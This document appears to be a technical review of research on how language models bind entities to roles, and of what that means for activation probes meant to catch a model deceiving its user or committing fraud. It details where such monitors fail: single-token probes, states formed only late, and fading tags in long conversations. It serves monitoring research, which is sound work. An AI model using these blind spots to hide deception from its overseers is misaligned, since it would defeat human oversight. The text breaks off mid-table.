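Both produce the same features: contractor-agent, model-agent, user-patient, auditor-patient, deceive and warn. The "model-agent" feature doesn't specify whether the model is deceiving or warning. An alarm based on these features would go off whether the model commits a fraud or reports one.

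### Smolensky's tensor product

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed a more general method. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method assigns a vector $f$ to each filler, such as the model or the user, and a vector $r$ to each role, such as agent or patient. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ binds a filler to a role. It is a table of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$, with $f_i r_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. A whole sentence is represented by the sum of the tables for its bindings.

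Let the agent role be $(1,0)$, the patient role $(0,1)$, the model $(1,0)$ and the user $(0,1)$. Using the same numbers for entities and roles does no harm, because the entity determines the row and the role determines the column. Leaving out the verb again, "the model deceives the user" is

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

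and "the user deceives the model" is

$$M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The plain sum of the model and user vectors is $(1,1)$ in both cases, but the matrices differ in every entry.

A linear probe can check for one known pair of filler and role. To test whether the model is the agent, the top-left entry gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0, so the score is 1 for $M_1$ and 0 for $M_2$. For any filler $f$ and role $r$ that the monitor's designer knows in advance, the probe multiplies the matrix entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by $f_i r_j$ and adds up the results.

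To find out who the agent is, whoever it may be, one multiplies the matrix by the role vector:

$$M_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first result is the vector for the model and the second is the vector for the user. Smolensky calls this unbinding. While a linear probe gives a single number about an entity chosen beforehand, unbinding returns the entity's own vector. Unbinding is linear as long as the role vector is fixed. If the role vector also has to come from the activations, the monitor must multiply activation values by one another, which a linear probe can't do. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also tried a quadratic probe when they looked for agents and patients in the J-space.

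### Entities the monitor has not met

Knowing who the agent is matters once the model deals with someone who was not in the monitor's training examples. Suppose a monitor has learned the probe for "the model is the agent" from sentences about the model and the user, with an alarm threshold of 0.5. An auditor now appears, whose vector is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. "The auditor deceives the user" becomes

$$M_3 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

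The probe reads the top-left entry, 0.6, and raises an alarm about the model because the auditor's vector partly resembles the model's. Multiplying by the agent vector instead gives $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which the monitor can compare with the vectors of everyone in the conversation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the auditor's vector might be almost at right angles to the model's. The probe would then correctly give a score close to 0, but the operator still wouldn't learn who the deceiver was. Nobody could list in advance all the entities that a model will encounter as it works with subagents, other companies' software and unfamiliar people.

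But unbinding requires good role vectors. If the patient role were $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ instead of $(0,1)$, multiplying "the model deceives the user" by the agent vector would return $(1,\ 0.6)$, which is the model plus 0.6 times the user. Smolensky calls this an intrusion. For role vectors of equal length, its size is the cosine of the angle between them, so the more alike two roles are, the more their fillers mix. Multiplying by a corrected vector instead, here $(1,\ -0.75)$, removes the intrusion because its dot product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. Such a vector exists whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Anyone building a monitor would have to estimate the role vectors from a model's activations, and errors in those estimates would probably cause some intrusion.

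Tensor products also fail to distinguish the sentences about the contractor if agent and patient are the only roles. Unbinding the agent then returns the contractor plus the model for both sentences. Smolensky describes the same confusion with letters. If the only roles are first and second position, the pairs "ab" and "cd" together have the same representation as "ad" and "cb". More specific roles, such as the agent of deceiving, solve the problem. These roles can also be built from tensor products, so that each binding becomes entity $\otimes$ verb $\otimes$ role. A clause can also fill a role in a larger one, as "the model deceives the auditor" does in "the user suspects that the model deceives the auditor".

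Tensor products grow quickly: with vectors of 4,000 numbers, a product of two has 16 million entries and a product of three has 64 billion. Wattenberg and Viégas jokingly call the method a cheat because the result doesn't fit in the space it came from. They describe later schemes that compress it back to the original length but allow only approximate unbinding. They also report mixed evidence that trained networks work this way. One study of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, had largely negative results, while another study found signs of tensor products in recurrent networks, an older design. Language models may bind by other means, such as binding IDs, abstract tags shared by an entity and its attribute.

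### Whether the parts do any causal work

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, posed a dilemma for Smolensky. If a network's processes don't respond to the parts of its representations, nothing about the network explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If they do respond to the parts, the network is at best a way of building the kind of symbol system that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended. Smolensky thought that tensor products avoided both outcomes.

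In *Language of Thought* (1997), Aydede recounts Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a tensor product doesn't contain its parts. The written sentence "the model deceives the user" contains the words "the model", and a machine can react to them. In a tensor product, each entry is a sum over all the bindings, and generally no group of units holds the vector for "the model" by itself. On their view, parts that aren't there can't cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to them. A tensor product would at most represent a sentence's structure without having that structure itself.

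According to Aydede, Smolensky and the philosopher Tim van Gelder replied that a process can be sensitive to structure without storing the parts separately. They conceded that existing networks might not yet reason well enough to prove this, but saw no reason to think it impossible in principle. David Chalmers claimed to have built a network that was sensitive to structure in this way.

The arithmetic gives Smolensky's side some support. A later layer that multiplies the matrix by the agent vector will produce $(1,0)$ in one case and $(0,1)$ in the other, so its output depends on who the agent is, even if no unit stands for the agent. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the matrix entries cause the output and that "the agent" is only a convenient description of them.

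For monitoring, it matters less whether the parts are literally present than whether changing a binding changes what the model does. Adding $(u - m) \otimes (\text{agent} - \text{patient})$ to $M_1$ turns it into $M_2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If a network used this code, a researcher could make only that edit and check whether the network now named the user as the deceiver. If it did, the binding would have a causal role, regardless of what philosophers call its parts.

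The philosophical dispute continued for years. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether the networks proposed since 1988 met the challenge, and Fodor maintained in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that Smolensky's solution still didn't work. Aydede thought both sides had attached too much importance to how a system stores the parts. Aydede argued that a network with structured representations and processes that respond to their structure counts as a symbol system of the kind Fodor wanted, though a new and possibly exciting one.

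### A feature for every sentence

All this machinery would be unnecessary if the model had one feature for "the model deceives the user" and another for "the user deceives the model". The two sentences would then have different features, and an ordinary linear probe could tell them apart. Networks do seem to form some features for combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas cite an analysis of a language model that found no general feature for English prepositions, but found one for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry.

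Giving each sentence its own feature would require too many features. With 100 entities and 50 relations, there are $100 \times 99 \times 50 = 495{,}000$ sentences of the form "X does something to Y". That is manageable, since Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features. But if each of the 100 entities can take any of ten attitudes to each sentence, such as suspecting, denying or planning it, the number rises to 495 million, and every further level of nesting multiplies it by another thousand. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this a "grotesque explosion of primitives" and cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as seconds in the history of the universe.

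A model needs features only for useful combinations, so the explosion is smaller in practice. Rarity is a harder problem. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an autoencoder to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. "The model deceives the auditor's assistant" is surely rarer. Using a separate feature for each combination also brings back a problem that Greff and colleagues criticized, the lack of a common format. If the features for deceiving the user and deceiving the auditor are unrelated directions, training a monitor on one does not help it detect the other.

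A dedicated direction may therefore be good enough for a monitor with a fixed target, such as this model deceiving its current user, and a probe can learn that direction from examples. But if each pairing of deceiver and deceived has its own unrelated direction, the operator needs new examples for every new party the model could deceive.

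## How language models tie attributes to entities

Although neither a separate feature for every sentence nor a full tensor product is practical for a language model, models can read who lives where once and then answer questions about it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that they do this with binding IDs, abstract tags that an entity shares with its attribute. Later work has revised this account, mostly for longer texts and texts in which the facts change.

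### Binding IDs

The main task in Feng and Steinhardt's study uses short texts that place, say, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model, in most experiments LLaMA-30B, then has to complete a sentence about which city one of them lives in. The names and countries are random, so the model can't have memorised the pairs in training, and the link between Alice and France must be somewhere in the activations. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

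1. For the $k$-th pair in the text, the model forms a binding ID $k$ that doesn't depend on which person or country is in the pair.
2. The activations at the person's token encode the person and $k$.
3. The activations at the country's token encode the country and $k$.
4. To answer a question about a person, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches that person's.

Feng and Steinhardt add that nothing else in those activations affects the answer. This leads to two predictions, which they tested by editing activations while the model ran.

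The first prediction is factorizability, meaning that each token's activations can be exchanged separately. Suppose another text has Italy in its first pair. Copying the activations at "Italy" over those at "France" should make the model answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob, because both countries have the ID of a first pair. The model's probabilities changed as predicted. When the researchers replaced the person as well, the model gave the new country's capital for the new person and had no clear preference when asked about the old one. During these edits, they held all other activations fixed so that the new country couldn't affect Bob's tokens.

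The other prediction is position independence. If the model matches IDs, the positions of the tagged activations in the text shouldn't matter. The models in the study apply position information afresh at every layer, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing its activations. They shifted the apparent positions of the two people until the two had traded places. The answers hardly changed, although a model that bound by location would have reversed them. Moving the countries had a small effect, making whichever country came later a more likely answer no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later answers and correct for it in their accuracy scores.

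### Changing only the tag

The simplest way to store a tag with its content is to add two vectors. For a person $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$, the hypothesis is

$$h_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ gives the content vector and $b$ the ID vector. The ID vectors can't be observed alone, but their differences can be estimated. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the average activation of countries in first pairs from the average for countries in second pairs, using 500 sampled texts. The countries themselves average out, leaving $\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$. Adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country and subtracting it from the second swaps their IDs without touching their content. The same procedure works for people.

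The table gives the share of questions on which LLaMA-30B still favoured the original pairing.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same edits to both, with random vectors of equal length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

There were only two candidate answers, so an accuracy near zero means that the model almost always gave the other person's city. The "swap both" row rules out simple damage from the edits, because two edits that each reverse the answer cancel out when combined, as they should if the model is comparing tags.

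A small example shows why. Take "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok." Let the ID part of an activation be $(1,0)$ for the first pair and $(0,1)$ for the second, and let the model compare IDs by their dot product. Asked about Bob, it compares Bob's ID with each city's:

$$\text{Paris: } (0,1)\cdot(1,0) = 0, \qquad \text{Bangkok: } (0,1)\cdot(0,1) = 1$$

The answer is Bangkok. The difference between the IDs is $(-1,1)$. Adding it to Paris gives $(0,1)$, and subtracting it from Bangkok gives $(1,0)$, so Bob, whose ID is $(0,1)$, now matches Paris. If Alice and Bob then swap IDs too, Bob has $(1,0)$ and matches Bangkok again.

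LLaMA-65B also used the edited pairing in further reasoning. In a harder version, the question stated which colour the resident of each city liked, and the model had to give a person's favourite colour. It got 73% and 79% right for the two people. Swapping one set of IDs reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both sets restored it to 71% and 77%.

The IDs also carry over between different kinds of text. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added differences measured on another task. IDs from texts about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 0.71 and IDs from texts about favourite foods raised it to 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the task's own IDs. Such edits worked better in larger models of the Pythia and LLaMA families. In LLaMA-13B, mixtures of ID vectors also worked as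 IDs if they were far enough apart, but when two IDs were close together, the model's answers were no better than chance.

### What a monitor that scores single tokens misses

In this mechanism, the fact that Alice lives in Paris isn't stored at any one token. It consists in a match between the ID at "Alice" and the ID at "Paris". Suppose a monitor has to raise an alarm when Alice lives in Paris. These four texts contain the same words, and the numbers are the binding IDs:

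| Text | Tokens with their IDs | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok. | Alice 1, Paris 1, Bob 2, Bangkok 2 | Yes |
| Bob lives in Bangkok. Alice lives in Paris. | Bob 1, Bangkok 1, Alice 2, Paris 2 | Yes |
| Alice lives in Bangkok. Bob lives in Paris. | Alice 1, Bangkok 1, Bob 2, Paris 2 | No |
| Bob lives in Paris. Alice lives in Bangkok. | Bob 1, Paris 1, Alice 2, Bangkok 2 | No |

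The two texts that should raise an alarm contain, between them, the same eight combinations of word and ID as the two harmless texts. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever any single token scores high enough, a token that sets it off in one of the alarming texts also occurs in a harmless text and sets it off there. Averaging the token scores fails too, because the scores of the two alarming texts add up to the same total as those of the two harmless ones, so the alarming texts can't both be above a threshold with both harmless ones below it. Both methods fail however complicated the function that scores each token is. To detect the match, a monitor has to combine activations from different positions in some other way, for example by multiplying them together, as an attention layer does when it compares tokens.

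Activations hold more than the word content and ID assumed in this argument, because attention copies information forward from earlier tokens. Sometimes the binding itself ends up at one token. Feng and Steinhardt found such a case in multiple-choice questions where Tulu-13B had to track which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". They copied in the activations from the end of "Negative" in a text with the letters reversed, and the model's answers switched almost completely, although the copied tokens were the same in both texts. Those activations must have included the letter as well as the option. A probe on one token could in principle read this "direct binding", so what a simple monitor can detect depends on which mechanism the model uses for a given text.

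### Tags that follow the order of mention

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for the tag using texts that listed seven boxes and their contents. They collected Llama-2-7B's activations at the box's name in the question and searched for the directions along which these activations varied most. Along one of these directions, the boxes were arranged in the order the text introduced them.

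Moving an activation along this direction changed the model's answer. In one text, Box Z held coffee, and the next four boxes held a stone, a map, a coat and a string, in that order. One step along the direction changed the answer for Box Z to the stone. Two and three steps both gave the map, and four gave the string, so the coat never came up. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range of values, so a fixed step can land in the same range twice or skip one.

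This is compatible with position independence, because a pair's order in the list is different from its token position. Dai and colleagues put filler words of various lengths before the list, which moved every box to a later token without changing the order. The value along the ordering direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. Feng and Steinhardt had moved tokens only after the model had tagged the pairs. Both results fit a model that tags pairs by order of appearance and does not use their exact positions afterward.

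The numbers don't depend much on whether the text connects the two things, which is a more serious difficulty for monitoring. When the researchers rewrote the texts so that the coffee and Box Z were "scattered around", the ordering values of boxes and objects remained almost as strongly correlated as before. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order. If a monitor found the same number on "the contractor" and on "forged invoice", it might only mean that each was the first of its kind mentioned in the text.

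### Three ways of retrieving an answer

Most of this evidence comes from lists of two to seven pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of 20. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two binding tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. They found that retrieval by order, which they call the positional mechanism, is only one of three mechanisms the models use.

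The **positional** mechanism finds the group that contains the entity in the question and retrieves the answer by that group's number. The **lexical** mechanism finds the group that contains the queried word itself. The **reflexive** mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer's token.

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers needed a case in which they would disagree. They ran the model on two texts:

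| Group | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Just before the model retrieved its answer to the second question, the researchers copied the activation at the last token into the run on the original text. If this activation encodes "group 2", the model should output "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the model should output "ale", which Ann loves in the original text. If it points to "pie", the model should output "pie". If the copied activation has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

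Gemma-2-2B mostly gave the positional answer when it pointed to the first or last groups in the list, but only about 20% of the time when it pointed to the middle. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted came from near the indicated group, suggesting that the positional mechanism locates the group only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise, and which one the model used depended on the answer's position within its group.

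This dependence arises because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can contain information about Tim, but those at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. A model asked who loves tea therefore has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" from the activations at "tea", because it can't find "Tim" by searching for a token marked with "tea".

Since the pointer and the answer lead to the same word, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to check that they hadn't copied the answer itself. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. The copied activation then didn't make the model output "cod", as expected of a pointer to a token that isn't there. Copying the activation one layer later, after retrieval, did make the model output "cod".

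They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of only one group. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average for similarity to Gemma-2-2B's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A model with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability (0.50).

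The claim that only content and binding ID matter is therefore wrong for long lists. A monitor that reads only the positional tag would do well on the first and last parties in a conversation but might confuse those in the middle with their neighbours.

### A grid of entities and relations

A single number per pair is also limited because a person can have a birthplace, a home and an employer, and the tag has to distinguish between them. The same problem arose with the contractor and the model, since both were agents.

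Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that models tie an attribute to an entity with a pair of numbers, called a cell, one for the entity and one for the relation. In a text where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, the cell for Berlin is (entity 2, relation 2). They fitted a linear map from the activations at words like "Berlin" to these two numbers in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. A few dimensions were enough to recover both numbers almost perfectly, and the plotted activations formed a rough grid.

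The grid also affects the model's answers. When the researchers moved the activation at "Berlin" across the plane, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the activations within the grid's dimensions reduced accuracy, while equal disturbances in random dimensions had little effect. Relations with similar meanings lay close together in the grid, so it records more than order.

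The argument about single tokens needs a qualification, because a probe on one token can apparently identify which entity an attribute belongs to. In an application to gender stereotypes, the texts said, for example, that the nurse lived in Singapore, the CEO lived in Canada, and the person in Canada was female. From the activation at "female" alone, the map identified the right entity in 94% of cases that went against the stereotype and 95% of those that agreed with it. But the probe's output is a number, "entity 2", and the monitor has to look at the other tokens to learn that entity 2 is the CEO. It has to translate the relation number into a relation in the same way.

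The maps also don't transfer well to new subjects without adjustment. One fitted to texts about cities did worse on other subjects until the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference in activations between the two kinds of text. A monitor's designer would need labelled examples of the new kind of text to estimate that shift.

Tags may also record whether a value is real, imagined or believed. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave three small models texts in which a cup was blue in reality and green in a painting. A subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour the model reported. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a belief, also controlled others, such as a hypothetical or the past, far better than a random subspace did. Steele and colleagues call this tag a space index.

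It is more useful than an ordering number for monitoring stance, since it could help separate a fraud somebody imagines from one that happened. However, it doesn't mark what the model itself intends to do, and the experiments mostly concerned the colours of everyday objects.

### Why models form such tags

Attention is designed to compare tokens, so it might be responsible for binding. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch. In a minimal binding task, the network was given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of real words, and had to answer "tall". They then swapped the estimated binding IDs and counted how often the answer flipped.

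Ordinary transformers, the type of network behind language models, flipped in 100% of cases, as did networks with no attention. The variety of the training data made more difference. The flip rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and to 44% when every token served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. The second result suggests that networks rely less on abstract tags when a word's identity reveals its role.

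Correct answers don't prove that a network uses tags. On another task, continuing an abstract pattern, Li and Webb found networks that generalised to new examples with a flip rate of only 5%. The flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. These networks are tiny compared with a deployed model, but the result raises a doubt about the assistant and the user, the entities that matter most to a monitor. They nearly always play the same roles in chat transcripts, so a model might rely on those usual roles instead of the tags it uses for Alice and Bob. Researchers would have to test this directly.

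### When the facts change

In all these experiments, the facts stay as the text first gives them, but in conversations people hand over tasks, cancel orders and drop plans. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models don't seem to keep a running picture of the situation and revise it with each sentence, as a reader might.

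Their texts describe seven boxes containing objects, followed by a series of operations, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. Each text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at the last word. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in, regardless of which box the final phrase named. For objects mentioned in the text, their accuracy stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the final phrase, and reached an accuracy of almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

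Further probes accurately identified which objects the text had mentioned. So at the last word, the model has something like a list of all the objects, without their boxes, along with the contents of the one box the question is about. The researchers did not find the updated contents at the sentences that described the operations. If the model worked through the operations in order from layer to layer, earlier states of the box should appear in earlier layers, but the researchers found that they did not. The model seems to gather all the relevant facts in parallel once it has the question.

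Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by intervening on activations. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then says to swap them. A model that updated its picture would now store "sock" with Box R. In the alternative they propose, the model leaves the original tags as they are and applies the swap to the tag in the question:

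$$\rho(1) = 2, \qquad \rho(2) = 1, \qquad \rho(k) = k \text{ for every other } k$$

When the model is asked about Box R, which has tag 1, it computes $\rho(1) = 2$ and retrieves the object with tag 2 from the original description.

Tracing information flow in Gemma-2-9B showed that the sock's identity went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated Box R. Information about the boxes went through the swap instruction, and most of the rebinding happened at the answer position. A set of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads was enough to reach an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. In the Gemma models, the tag affected both sides of the heads' comparison between tokens, while in the Llama models it mainly affected the earlier token's side, so a method for reading the tag in one family may need changes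 for another.

Models handle the removal of an object differently, and rather badly. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marks the removed object's token with a "remove tag", which makes the object a less likely answer for every box. Erasing this tag brought the object back, but erasing a more specific signal that probes found at the box's number did not. Because the tag affects every box, a model may lose an object that was removed from one box but is in another. For example, if a hat is in Box 3 and the text then says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped it in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When the text removed an object from one box and put it into another, the smaller model lost it 62% of the time and the larger one only 1%, so at least some of these failures become rarer with scale.

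### A state that may not exist until something asks for it

These results mean that while the model reads, its activations contain the original pairs with their tags and the later sentences that change them, but may not contain the up-to-date fact. The model may combine the pairs with the changes only when a question, or its own next sentence, requires the result.

One message might say that a contractor will send a client a false invoice, and a later message that the model will send it instead. If the model handles tasks the way it handles objects in boxes, a monitor that checks for "the model will send the false invoice" at the end of the later message may find nothing, even with a perfect probe. The current assignment might first appear when the model starts to draft the email. That leaves little time for monitoring, but the assignment is easier to detect because it is now at one position.

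In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) confirm that an answer becomes readable at the last token of the question. They gave 16 models lists of eight pairs and trained probes on that token. When they changed only which entity the question named, the probe's answer generally changed to match. It did so 37 percentage points more often, on average, than the 12.5% expected from picking from the list at random. However, they report limits for bindings that a later instruction overwrites, as in the invoice example.

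The operator could also add "Who will send the invoice?" to the end of the conversation and run the model on it. This would force the model to combine the facts, but it takes extra computation, and the model's answer may differ from what guides its actions. Alternatively, the monitor could match the tags itself, as propositional probes do, but it would then have to apply any later changes too.

The absence of a running picture is not proven, because a linear probe can miss information that is spread over several tokens or stored nonlinearly. Tang and colleagues also note that earlier work found step-by-step updating across layers in toy models fine-tuned to track a sequence of rearrangements. They suspect that their own models don't need it because the texts name every object explicitly. A model that writes out its reasoning can also put intermediate states into the text and retrieve them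 at later tokens like any other fact.

### From short lists to long conversations

In all the accounts, models attach some index to entities and attributes, and editing it changes the answer. The accounts differ on what the index contains. The ordering direction barely reflects whether two things are related, whereas one dimension of the grid represents the relation. Dai and colleagues measured the ordering direction at the box's name in the question and the grid at the attribute in the text, so the two may be different stages of one process. They acknowledge that in their work on the grid they didn't examine how it interacts with other mechanisms, such as the pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

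Recall also tends to get worse as a prompt includes more entity-attribute pairs. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs a model can hold before its recall falls halfway from its accuracy on a single pair to chance. Among 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, this limit ranged from 3 pairs to at least 24, the most the test allowed. The median was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for newer ones. Size alone didn't guarantee a high limit. Pythia's stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. An experiment on two pairs is therefore well within the limits of most of these models and provides little evidence of how they behave near those limits.

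Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested length more directly by putting filler sentences between the groups. Their account held up well at first, but as the filler grew towards 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, until almost no positional information remained about the first half of the list apart from its first group. If this carries over to conversations, a tag that a monitor reads reliably in a short exchange could be too faint to read after a long one, particularly for a person mentioned early but not first.

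Dai and colleagues applied the grid to a standard collection of real documents, a harder test than filler. They recovered the indices better when the documents were more like those they had used to fit the map. They leave open which entities receive an index when a text mentions many, and what happens when something changes from entity to attribute. Both are routine in a conversation. For example, a user may mention an auditor in passing, and the model may later write to that auditor. Anyone building a monitor would need to know whether the model then gives the auditor a new index or keeps using the old one.

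## Reading bindings out: propositional probes and a test of the J-lens

A monitor can use binding IDs only if it can compare the tags on different tokens. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a tool that does this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. It produces the statements LivesIn(Carol, Italy) and LivesIn(Samuel, Japan) from the activations for "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan."

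### Naming the parts and matching them

The tool uses separate "domain probes" for names, countries, foods and occupations. The country probe has one direction $u_i$ for each of 16 countries. Each direction is the average activation for that country minus the average over all 16. At each token, the probe outputs the country whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation, or nothing if that dot product is below a threshold.

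A similarity score then determines which words belong together. For tokens $s$ and $t$ it is

$$d(s,t) = h_s^\top U S^2 U^\top h_t$$

The columns of $U$ are 50 directions that span what Feng and colleagues call the binding subspace, and the diagonal matrix $S$ weights them by importance. The score is a weighted dot product of the two activations, restricted to these 50 dimensions (out of 5,120). It should be high when the two tokens have matching tags. The score multiplies activations from different positions, which is necessary to detect such a match.

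The lookup works as follows:

1. The name probe finds the tokens that hold names.
2. The other probes find the tokens that hold countries, foods and occupations.
3. For each of those tokens, the tool computes $d$ with every name and picks the name with the highest score.
4. It outputs a statement whose relation depends on the kind of word: LivesIn for a country, LikesToEat for a food and WorksAs for an occupation.

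Suppose the binding subspace had only two dimensions, weighted equally, and the activations in it were $(1,0)$ for Carol, $(0,1)$ for Samuel and $(0.9,\ 0.2)$ for Italy. Italy's similarity is 0.9 with Carol and 0.2 with Samuel, so the tool outputs LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

This avoids the need for a separate direction for every statement. With 60 names and 71 attributes, there are 4,260 possible statements, but the tool needs only 131 directions and one subspace. It can also output a statement that never occurred in its training examples.

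### Finding the binding subspace

Feng and Steinhardt's earlier method could swap two tags, but it didn't show which directions the tags occupy or how a person's tag relates to the matching country's tag. Feng and colleagues derived the tags' subspace from the model's own answers rather than fitting a similarity score to labelled pairs, which might capture only the tags in those examples.

They took a text about two people and two countries and moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them, and likewise the countries' tags. The model could then only guess who lived where. Next they added a vector $x$ to the first person's activation and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same to the countries with a vector $y$. $F(x,y)$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct country when asked about each person. It is 0.5 without the added vectors and rises if $x$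 and $y$ restore the link between person and country. If the effect of each vector is linear,

$$F(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2} + x^\top H y, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}$$

In a two-dimensional example, the top-left entry of $H$ is 0.3 and the others are zero. With $x = y = (1,0)$, $F$ is 0.8, so the model mostly answers correctly. Reversing $y$ to $(-1,0)$ lowers $F$ to 0.2, so the model mostly gives the wrong pairing. With $x = y = (0,1)$, $F$ stays at 0.5 because the second dimension is not involved in binding. In the real model, a standard decomposition of $H$ ranks directions by how strongly they restore the link, and the top 50 form the subspace.

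Feng and colleagues tested the subspace on texts about three people. They swapped only the parts of two people's activations that lay in the subspace, and the model then swapped those two people's countries. This worked for every pair, even though the subspace came from texts about two people. A subspace found by training directly on swaps worked for the first and second people but not for the second and third.

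### Accuracy on stories, translations and attacks

The main experiments used Tulu-2-13B. Each text stated where each of two people lived, what they liked to eat and what work they did, six facts in all. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts that followed a fixed template, then tested them on versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They did, however, use some stories and translations to choose the probes' thresholds. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact.

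The table shows the share of texts for which all six statements were right and the average overlap between the decoded and the true statements. Overlap is the number of statements in both sets divided by the number in either, so a text with five statements right and one wrong scores $5/7$, or 0.71.

| Text | All right: probes | All right: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
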